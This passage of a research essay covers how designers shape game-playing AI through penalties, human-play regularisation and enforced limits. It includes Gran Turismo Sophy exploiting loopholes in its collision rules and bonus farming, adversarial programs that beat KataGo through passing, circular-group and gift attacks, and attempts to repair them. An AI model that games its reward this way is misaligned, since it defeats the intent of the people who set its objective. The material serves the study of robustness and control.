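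Go players have also noticed that self-taught programs from different teams favour similar openings, with early invasions at the 3-3 point. This agreement is limited evidence that the game itself leads to these openings, because the programs are not very independent and their similar design could also explain it. Leela Zero, an open-source program, closely copied AlphaGo Zero's published design. Wu notes that it also trained at times on games from ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's work. Agreement between AlphaGo Zero and human professionals is more convincing, because people learned Go without a residual network or 4.9 million games of self-play.

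The rules of the game don't fully determine how a system learns to play, though. In 2023 a DeepMind team led by Tom Zahavy trained a group of AlphaZero players and rewarded them for playing differently from one another. As a group, they solved about twice as many challenging chess puzzles as AlphaZero did. They all played by the same rules, so there must be more than one strong way to play chess, and ordinary AlphaZero had missed solutions that differently trained players could find. Its designers had not trained it for variety beyond what random exploration provided.

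These findings are compatible if some positions have one clearly best move and others have several that are almost equally good. Most strong programs will find a clearly best move, whatever their designers chose. When several moves are almost equally good, a slightly different network or search setting, such as the constant c in AlphaZero's search, can change which one the program plays. Design choices would then have the most influence on single moves in the positions where designers are least able to foresee the effect.

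### General character and single moves

The strongest evidence is that designers can influence the general character of a program's play. They can make a Go program try to win by larger margins, make a chess program imitate club players, or produce sharper chess games by changing how pawns move. These effects are large, and their direction is often predictable, at least when designers change the objective. Choices about the network also have large effects, but so far researchers have mainly shown effects on how strong a program becomes and how quickly.

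The experiments do not show that designers have comparable control over single moves. Every design choice probably changes some moves, but the designers could not have selected those moves in advance. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of a trivial change, such as retraining the same program from different random weights, so it is unclear how stable details like the choice of openings are. If retraining changed the openings, they would depend partly on chance as well as on the designers' choices.

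Designers may not know what a choice will lead to when they make it, but they can find out a good deal before they let the program play anyone else. Tomašev and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero can simulate the equivalent of decades of human play within a day. They could train it on a chess variant, have Kramnik study the games, and only then recommend the variant to anyone. People who can do this are in a much better position than Wiener's driver, who hits the wall before he can react.

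## Steering conduct with penalties, human examples and operating limits

AlphaZero's designers wanted it to win and could reward exactly that. Other designers have also cared about how their programs win, and wanted, for example, a racing driver that does not ram people or an ally that people can work with. To get such behavior, they have added penalties to the objective, trained programs on human examples, and restricted what the programs can see and do.

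### Penalties in Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy is a program that drives in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic PlayStation racing game. Sony AI developed it with help from Polyphony Digital, the game's maker. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that within a day or two of training the program was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in their data.

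Good manners were harder to teach, because racing's rules on contact between cars are ambiguous. Human judges called stewards review each incident and rely heavily on context to decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. The game can detect that two cars have touched, but not who was to blame.

The team's objective was a weighted sum of rewards and penalties, with weights that people tuned by hand for each track.

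| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the centre line of the track, counted only while the car is on course |
| Passing bonus | Ground gained on nearby cars, with an equal loss for ground given up |
| Off-course and wall penalties | Time spent off the track or against a wall, with a higher charge at higher speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres sliding in a different direction from the one they point in (not used on the Sarthe track) |
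| Any-collision penalty | A fixed charge for touching another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | The square of the difference in velocity when the program hits a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed charge for contact that the program probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight (Sarthe only) |

Several components exist because a simpler objective produced the wrong behaviour. When rewarded only for progress, the program learned to follow a fast opponent rather than risk a pass. The passing bonus fixed this, and the matching penalty stopped the program from dropping back and overtaking the same car repeatedly to collect the bonus.

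Collisions took the most work. At first the team penalised every collision, which made the program too cautious. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), it sometimes braked near other cars or gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained a version with very large penalties. This version pulled off to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove round alone.

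The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the program caused. It had too few labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so it talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. Every version had loopholes that let the program hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before the first public race, the program drove against some of Polyphony's best players. It pushed them out of the way and blocked them so aggressively that, by their account, it would have been thrown out of a real event.

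The final objective combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for the worst kinds. The small penalty left no loopholes, because the game detects all contact. The larger penalties discouraged clearly bad driving without making the program avoid other cars altogether.

The size of a collision penalty is hard to choose because its effect also depends on how the opponents in training drive. Suppose that completing a pass earns 3 points of reward and that an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of causing a collision. With a penalty of 5 points per collision, the expected loss from an attempt is 0.5 points, so the program tries to pass. With a penalty of 50, the expected loss is 5, and the program stays behind. If the penalty is 5 but the opponents in training drive so badly that 70 per cent of attempts end in a collision, the expected loss is 3.5, and the program again learns to stay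 behind.

In the team's experiments, programs that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they met more capable opponents. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier versions of the program gave the best results for both avoiding collisions and staying competitive, so the team chose the training opponents by hand.

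Self-play alone would not have prepared the program to race people. Wurman and colleagues explain that a person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the program would. A program that has raced only against copies of itself has not learned to allow for this, so it hits the back of the other car and receives the penalty. AlphaZero's designers did not have this problem, because a chess player is never penalised for an opponent's mistake.

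### From the July defeat to the October victory

In July 2021 Sophy beat three leading players in time trials, in which each car tries to set the fastest lap. Four copies of it then raced as a team against four of the world's best players, all from Japan, and lost 86 points to 70. Sophy's team won the rematch in October, 104 to 52.

Between the two events, the team improved the training and the mix of opponents, enlarged the network, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. Because it made these changes together, the two results do not show how much any one of them helped. The team's later experiments are better evidence about the penalties. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties, the retrained versions were notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

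Sophy still committed fouls despite the penalties used in training. In July, the stewards gave Sophy's team two collision penalties and a warning, and the human team one penalty. In October, they penalised Sophy twice for excessive contact on Sarthe alone, where the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

People also chose which version of the program would race. Its driving kept changing slightly even after further training no longer improved it overall. A new version might be slightly worse in a tight sequence of corners than one that was slightly better at overtaking on a straight. The team saved versions at regular intervals, discarded most of them after automatic tests, and gave a committee a ranked spreadsheet, plots and videos of the rest. The committee's favourites then raced one another, and the finalists raced Polyphony's test drivers, whose opinions counted in the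 final decision.

The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a narrow chicane. A group of eight Sophys could get through fairly smoothly, but starts with human drivers always involved a fair amount of bumping. The team eventually used one version of the program for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. Even so, the Sophy that started in first place collided with a human driver in the chicane, slid off the track and fell to last, before recovering to win the race.

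The committee is relevant to control because its members could reject bad driving that they had not managed to define. Sophy could not fully track the stewards' reasons because it had no information about fault. The larger system, which included people who watched its races and rejected the versions that behaved badly, could track those reasons much better. But nobody on the committee chose the move that led to the collision in the chicane.

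### Diplomacy without human examples

Penalties work best when designers can say roughly what they want to prevent. That is much harder to say when good conduct means following unwritten conventions, as in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players can hardly succeed without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

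*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that Facebook's researchers trained by self-play with no human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA averaged about 78 per cent of the points against top human players. It did much worse in the full game. When the researchers placed one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, it scored 11 per cent, less than an equal share of 14.3 per cent.

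SearchBot was not necessarily the better player, because it scored only 1.1 per cent when it played alone against six DORAs. Each program did badly among players with unfamiliar conventions. In Diplomacy, a supporting order has no effect unless it exactly matches the move it supports, so two players who both want to cooperate can still fail.

The researchers then trained a second DORA by the same method but with different random numbers. When each version played alone against six copies of the other, one scored 7.5 per cent and the other 3.2 per cent. This small change, which the comparisons of chess and Go programs did not test, made the two programs incompatible. The designers made the same choices both times, so chance must have helped determine which conventions each program learned. Matthias's doubts about control are stronger in a game like this than in chess, because there are many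 workable ways to cooperate and the objective does not favour the human one.

### Staying close to human play

Designers can deal with this by giving the program a model of human play and penalising it for departing from that model. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind for Diplomacy. They first trained a network to imitate people, so that it gives each action a the probability τ(a) that a person would choose it. The program then looks for probabilities π that maximise

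Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the result the program expects, where Q(a) is the expected result of action a. The second sum, known as the KL divergence, measures how far π is from human play. It is zero when the two are identical. Designers choose λ, which sets the price of being different. The best solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the program divides the values on the right by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. (During the search the formula contains another term, which shrinks towards zero as the calculation continues.)

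In an invented example, an unusual move is worth 0.6 and people play it 5 per cent of the time. The usual move is worth 0.5 and people play it the other 95 per cent of the time. The odds of the unusual move are then 0.05/0.95 (about 0.053) multiplied by exp(0.1/λ).

| λ | exp(0.1/λ) | Odds of the unusual move | Chance of playing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.14 | about 12% |
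| 0.034 | 19 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 7.8 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 1,159 | 99.9% |

When λ is large, the program plays much as people do, and when λ is small, it almost always plays the better move. The two moves are equally likely when the better move's advantage of 0.1 equals λ times the logarithm of 19, because people play the usual move 19 times as often. A designer can therefore calculate how much better a move must be before the program plays it more often than the usual human move.

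The constant c in AlphaZero's search has a similar effect, as Jacob and colleagues showed in chess. They added a short search to the Maia networks, which imitate club players, and varied c, which controls how much weight the search gives to the network's human-like first guess. For players rated about 1900, the network alone predicted 53.2 per cent of moves. Adding search with c at 2 raised this to 54.3 per cent, but with c at 0.5 it fell to 52.4 per cent.

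Most of the settings tested also made the program stronger than the network alone, so designers had to choose between strength and resemblance to people only when c was quite small. This is probably because good players also look ahead, which a network that only imitates their moves does not do well.

### Diplodocus and CICERO among people

Meta trained Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy, by self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept that model fixed throughout. Another program, which started from human play and then trained by self-play without the penalty, drifted away from human conventions. It scored 15 per cent against a varied group of other programs, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per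 cent.

They also held a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. Sixty-two people took part, and the ranking covers the 43 participants, including programs, with at least five games.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
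| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best replies to a model that imitates people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% | 32 |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much more convincing. DORA's average score was close to an equal share, but experts who reviewed its games criticized its play harshly. One complained that DORA, playing France, had attacked Italy, its only ally. Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

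Diplodocus's settings suggest that the penalty had very little direct effect on its own moves. During a game, it assumed that players' values of λ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. In the example above, it would then play the unusual move whenever the advantage was more than about 0.0003. The penalty probably helped mainly by giving Diplodocus realistic expectations of other people and by helping it learn the value of positions in which people would keep playing like people.

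The designers also had only imprecise control over Diplodocus's character. All three experts who compared the programs without knowing which was which chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about almost everything else. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, another very weak. The first found Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring", and thought it made little effort to cooperate, although its training had kept it closer to human play. A larger λ evidently does not simply make a program more cooperative.

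Meta's CICERO plays the version of Diplomacy in which people negotiate in writing. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that its self-play training also penalised it for straying too far from human behaviour. In 2022 it entered an online league anonymously and sent 5,277 messages over 40 games. It averaged more than double the score of its human opponents and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

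Human examples were even more important here, since nothing would lead a program to use English if it learned to communicate only with copies of itself. Meta's team also added controls outside the language model. A planning program chose the moves each message should refer to, and filters rejected messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor. The filters did not rely on the language model learning to avoid such messages, but they could stop only those they detected.

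### Limits on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

DeepMind built AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II, in which each player commands many military units at once. OpenAI Five controls a team of five characters, called heroes, in the video game Dota 2. A program could win either game by acting faster or seeing more than a person can, rather than by better judgement, so the designers imposed limits to make the matches fairer.

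AlphaStar won its first matches, held privately against the professional players TLO and MaNa. In those matches it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player. DeepMind then required it to move a camera around the map, as people do, and it lost a live match to MaNa, though a single defeat is weak evidence that the camera made the difference. Canaan and colleagues report that the main criticism concerned how efficiently AlphaStar controlled many units at once. DeepMind later capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds.

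OpenAI Five had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's, but it had other advantages. It received exact figures for the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, whereas a person has to click on the units one by one. It could also specify an ability and a target directly, without imprecise mouse movements. An article on the technology site Motherboard called these advantages "basically cheating". Mike Cook, an AI researcher with a generally positive view of the project, pointed out that the five heroes still interrupted spells and combined their powers in ways that seemed impossible for people.

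Critics argue that limiting one ability leaves a system's other advantages in place. OpenAI had slowed the program's reactions, but that did little about its perfect information or the coordination of its heroes. Sony's team tested more rigorously whether reaction speed explained Sophy's advantage. Sophy reacts in about 25 milliseconds, while professional athletes take 200 to 250. The team retrained it with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. On one track, each version still set lap times that no person had matched, so quick reactions do not explain its advantage there.

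OpenAI also simplified the game. At first the program played with a small selection of heroes and with indestructible couriers, which carry items to the heroes. It could not fight Roshan, a powerful monster that teams often compete to kill. Players objected that this was not really Dota. OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions, though not the limit on heroes, before the program lost to professionals at the game's main tournament in 2018. The program beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019.

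Removing restrictions meant changing the game while the program was still learning it. OpenAI's training took about ten months, and its engineers did not want to start again whenever they changed the rules, the inputs or the size of the network, so they used a method they called surgery. In the simplest case, they gave the network a new input and set the weights of that input's connections to zero. The network then played exactly as before, because the new input was multiplied by zero, and further training could gradually adjust those weights to make use of it.

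Surgery lets designers correct their choices partway through training, but the result may not be as good as if they had made the right choices from the start. It saved OpenAI a great deal of time. OpenAI later trained a new program from random weights with the final settings and reported that it won more than 98 per cent of its games against the version that had gone through surgery.

Canaan and colleagues think that no contest between people and programs can be completely fair, because their bodies and ways of thinking differ too much. Wurman and colleagues accept this and say they aimed to make Sophy's races "fair enough". A spectator who knows that OpenAI Five reads exact numbers can still take that into account when judging its victory over OG.

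### Enforced limits and learned preferences

The game's physics limited how hard Sophy could brake, even if braking harder would have earned it more reward. This is an enforced limit, like the rule that AlphaZero's search can consider only legal moves. Sophy's tendency to avoid hitting other cars is a learned preference. Sophy could steer into an opponent, but doing so in training had usually lowered its total reward.

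The difference between enforced limits and learned preferences matters most in unfamiliar situations. An enforced limit does not depend on what the program has learned, so it holds on a new track or against a new opponent, provided that the software imposing it works. A learned preference is reliable only to the extent that the new situation resembles those in training. In race starts at Sarthe, for example, Sophy got through the chicane fairly smoothly with copies of itself but bumped into human drivers there.

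Limits are therefore preferable where designers can use them, but software can enforce a limit only on something it can check before the program acts. A computer can check whether a chess move is legal because it knows the position and the history of the game exactly, but it can't be sure whether a car will hit another, because that depends partly on what the other driver does next. All of Sophy's collisions took place within its limits on braking and steering. Its designers could have forbidden it to come within five metres of any car, which would have left few collisions but made overtaking almost impossible.

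The penalty for departing from human play falls between the two. In the formula, an action with a τ of exactly zero is never played, whatever its value, but a network that imitates people rarely gives a probability of exactly zero. If τ is one in a million for a strange move and close to 1 for the usual one, then at a λ of 0.02 the program will prefer the strange move once its estimated advantage exceeds about 0.28. A large enough error in Q can therefore overcome even this strong penalty, and such errors are more likely in positions that the program has rarely encountered.

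Designers can also use limits to keep a program away from unfamiliar situations. OpenAI restricted the choice of heroes so that its program never faced one it had not trained with. Cook warned that it might still struggle with tactics that had never come up in self-play. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4 per cent of its competitive games, yet one team beat it ten times in a row. At the average 0.6 per cent chance per game, the probability of ten straight wins would have been less than one in a billion billion. These players were presumably better than most, but they had probably also found a weakness that they could exploit repeatedly despite the limits on the program.

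## Whether a known fault can be removed: the case of Go programs

A weakness like the one OpenAI Five's opponents probably found matters much less if designers can remove it once they know about it. KataGo, Wu's open-source Go program, is a good test of whether they can, because researchers found a serious fault in it in 2022, and they and Wu have tried several times to repair it.

### An adversary for KataGo

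In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. They used AlphaZero's method with two main changes. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its look-ahead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run positions through that network but did not use its weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

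The first adversary won by passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without look-ahead, would pass while it was behind under the scoring rules it had been set to use. The adversary then passed too, and won 99.9 per cent of games. The team removed the fault with a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. This rule is an enforced limit, like the physics that restricted Sophy's braking. With the rule in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

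The team trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary won all 1,048 games in which KataGo played without look-ahead. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 36 games out of 50 when the program used 10 million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

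Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Other programs besides KataGo have such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues report that an adversary built by Timbers and colleagues won 65 per cent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 visits.

People can use the second adversary's plan without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a team member whom CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes as an amateur, learned it from the game records. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. KataGo is stronger in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap when he beat it 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times'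 *Humans strike back* (2026).

### The circular group

In Go, neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group.

The adversary sets up a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, while KataGo does too little to save it. For most of the game KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often revises this only one move before the capture. By then the ring may contain so many stones that the game is lost. A novice can learn to avoid this after a short explanation.

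Wu theorizes that KataGo learned to count liberties in a way that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a loop. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a reader doubted that this fully explained the problem, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this ability supports the theory, since KataGo fails specifically when a large loop is present.

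To see how a count could go wrong, suppose that each stone adds its own liberties to a running total and passes the total to the next stone. In a row of stones, the total stops at the far end. In a ring, it can go round again, so that a ring with 6 liberties seems to have 12 after two circuits and looks safe when it is nearly captured. This is only a sketch, because KataGo's actual method is somewhere in its weights. Wang and colleagues got a little closer to it by comparing a position containing a ring with one that differed by a single stone and had no ring. The network's activity in the two positions was similar up to the 25th layer and clearly different in a few parts of the 26th.

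### Training on hand-made examples

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from hand-made positions in which the attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent, as Go players found other dangerous rings. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that after this change the KataGo network of May 2023, playing without look-ahead, beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of games. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47 per cent of its games against the May 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits.

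In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two later networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training. One new adversary used another kind of ring and won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. A second, trained with 6 per cent of the computing that KataGo had needed, won 91 per cent at 512 visits without using a ring.

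The researchers called this second method the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid this recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so the adversary saves a group it had virtually lost. KataGo's network had trained under such rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. Wu found that changing the repetition rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, he suggests that the network generalised too far, because the rule almost never matters and similar shapes are usually harmless.

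KataGo's developer added examples from both new adversaries to the training in February 2024. The researchers then trained another adversary, which makes KataGo build a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

The network can probably learn about rings, since it learned to handle the ones it had practised on. But its learning did not carry over to other rings, which people find no harder to deal with. It might have needed more practice, as well under 1 per cent of KataGo's training games started from such positions.

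### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues therefore gave KataGo much more practice, and against live opponents instead of hand-made positions. They started with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against an adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. In each round, it soon won more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against.

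The researchers then trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, starting from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the KataGo version it attacked. It also learned independently to use a ring, this time an elongated one. The adversary from the ninth round, which had used 26 per cent as much computing as KataGo, won 42 per cent of games even at 65,536 visits.

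A shortage of practice is therefore not enough to explain the fault, since 18 per cent is more than 200 times the original 0.08 per cent, but a shortage of variety might be. Wu points out that rings differ in their size, the space they enclose, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and much else. If they differed in only eight respects, with three possibilities for each, there would be 6,561 kinds. Once an adversary finds one kind that wins, it gains little by finding others, so KataGo may have met only a small fraction of the kinds in nine rounds.

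### A different network

Another possible cause was the convolutional network. Because its layers detect small patterns, it might learn to evaluate groups locally and fail on a ring of stones that spans much of the board. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other Go programs with the same weakness also use, or probably use, this kind of network.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program, only through self-play, with a vision transformer, a network in which any point on the board can directly influence any other. They estimate that the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary retrained to attack the program won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The program misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board, where they cannot be very large.

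So a program can have the fault without convolutional layers. The experiment does not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid it.

### Self-play as the suspected cause

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which all these programs use. They suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration.

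AlphaZero's training formula adjusts the network's estimate v when it differs from the result z, so an error could survive if the results agree with it. Suppose both copies of the network wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe. Neither tries to capture or protect it, the ring survives, and its owner wins. The result then agrees with the mistaken estimate, so training reinforces it. An opponent that attacked the ring would produce results that contradicted the estimate, but self-play does not supply one.

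This mechanism is plausible, but the case for it rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness might come from deep learning more generally. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* provides some evidence for that. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional Go network on a million human games, with no self-play, and the original adversary beat it in 70 per cent of games that started from positions with a ring. The figure is not comparable with KataGo's results, because the network was fairly small and the starting positions were dangerous, but it suggests that training on human games does not protect against the weakness.

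Wu's explanation fits both findings. He thinks the network has too little data about rings because they are rare in self-play. They are presumably rare in games between people too. On this view, self-play is harmful mainly because of the positions it leaves out, and training on human games would be no better if they left out the same ones.

### Newer networks

Ju and colleagues also built a network that alternates AlphaZero's residual blocks with transformer blocks. From the same starting positions, the original adversary beat it in only 24 per cent of games. This is a large improvement, but they used 24 starting positions and did not train a new adversary against the new network. Results against an old adversary can be very misleading. Tseng's transformer lost only 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but it lost most of its games to the retrained one despite having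 far more look-ahead.

KataGo has since adopted transformers as well. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against adversaries. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview, still lists circular groups among Go programs' weaknesses. The new networks may be harder to beat with circular groups, but testing this would require a newly trained adversary.

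### What the repairs achieved

The repairs had some success, but the results varied considerably with the adversary and with how much look-ahead KataGo had.

| Program | Adversary | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made examples | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
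| | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more examples | Oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from the version of *Beyond the Board* by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. The other figures come from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues.

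After the nine rounds, giving KataGo more look-ahead, with eight times as many visits, cut the fresh adversary's win rate from 81 to 4 per cent. The adversary's training had stopped making progress by then. The original adversary had won almost every game against the unrepaired program at 4,096 visits. Running the repaired KataGo at high settings therefore gives much better protection than before against an attacker with a modest budget.

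At 256 visits, the repairs did not increase the computing needed for an attack. The fresh adversary was winning over 60 per cent of games after about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor, less than the original adversary had needed against the unrepaired program. At higher visit counts, attacks needed considerably more computing, but the ninth-round adversary shows that an attacker with enough computing power could still win often.

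Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a program avoids game-losing blunders that a person would not make. This is a modest standard for a program that is otherwise far stronger than people, but none of the repaired programs met it, and a human expert could carry out several of the attacks against them.

The most hopeful finding is that, over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist known attacks took only one-eighteenth as much computing as finding them. With a faster way of finding attacks, the designers could run many more rounds, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still looking for weaknesses. Updating it this way would bring back Matthias's problem with machines that keep learning in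 use.

### Knowing a fault and being able to correct it

By 2024, KataGo's designers still had no reliable way to remove the circular fault, although they could recognise it, explain it to a beginner and generate as many examples as their computing resources allowed. They also knew roughly where in the network it showed up.

A diagnosed fault is easier to repair in a hand-written engine, because programmers who lower the weight for king attacks at least know they have changed that valuation in every position. KataGo has no single number for the safety of rings of stones. Its designers can supply examples, but they do not decide what the network generalises from them.

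Researchers could correct the passing fault because they could state exactly when a pass was safe. Writing a similar rule for rings would be much harder. Software can easily detect a ring, but whether the ring is in danger depends on how the coming fight will go, which KataGo misjudges. Forbidding rings would also rule out many good moves.

The KataGo case is better evidence for Matthias's view than move 37 is. DeepMind's engineers did not foresee move 37, but they had no wish to prevent it. KataGo's designers knew what kind of mistake to expect and wanted to prevent it but could not do so reliably, so being able to predict a fault evidently does not guarantee control over it.

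Since the discovery, KataGo tracks its designers' reasons only in part, because they now have a strong reason to protect threatened rings and its play has changed for only some of those rings. Tracing has become easier, because Wu and well-informed users now understand a limitation that nobody seems to have exploited in the program's first few years. They have full control over whether to warn others, allow more visits per move, or keep KataGo out of contests where an opponent would gain from using the attack. Anyone who ignored the published results would find it hard to claim that a lost ring was unforeseeable.

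## How much of the play people can come to understand

KataGo's designers could describe its fault with circular groups but not identify the calculation that caused it. Researchers have had more success with chess programs. They have found familiar chess ideas inside AlphaZero's network, taught some unfamiliar ones to grandmasters, and traced part of the calculation behind single moves in Leela Chess Zero. They have mostly studied the networks, since the search leaves a record that people can follow.

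### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a small model trained to read a concept out of a network's internal activity. The team counted as a concept any property of a position that can be expressed as a number, such as how freely a player's pieces can move or whether the player still has both bishops. It took the broader concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation and wrote 116 narrower ones itself.

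The main part of the network has 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, for every position. The team ran the network on up to 100,000 positions from human games, recorded the activations z in one layer, and chose weights w and a constant b so that

w · z + b

came as close as possible to the concept's value c. The fitting also penalised large weights, so the probe could rely on only a small share of the activations. Without this restriction, a probe might work out the concept for itself, which would reveal nothing about AlphaZero.

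The team then scored each probe on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − average of c)²

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an r² of 0. Suppose that four positions have mobility values of −2, 0, 1 and 5, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 1 and 3. The squared errors add up to 5 and the values' squared distances from their average add up to 26, so r² is 1 − 5/26, or about 0.81.

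The team repeated this for every layer and for many saved versions of the network from a million-step training run. By 64,000 steps, probes could reconstruct Stockfish's overall score from the middle layers with an r² above 0.75. AlphaZero had never seen a human game or Stockfish's evaluation, so it had developed a closely related evaluation on its own.

Probes for whether the opponent threatened immediate checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. Probes for threats in general and for the difference in material were most accurate in early layers, then got worse. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. A few concepts, mostly to do with pawns, were hard to detect in any layer.

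Some of the probes' errors probably reflected a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. The team examined the positions where the reconstructed Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such a capture because the program handles unfinished exchanges in its search, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account.

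### The order in which AlphaZero learned

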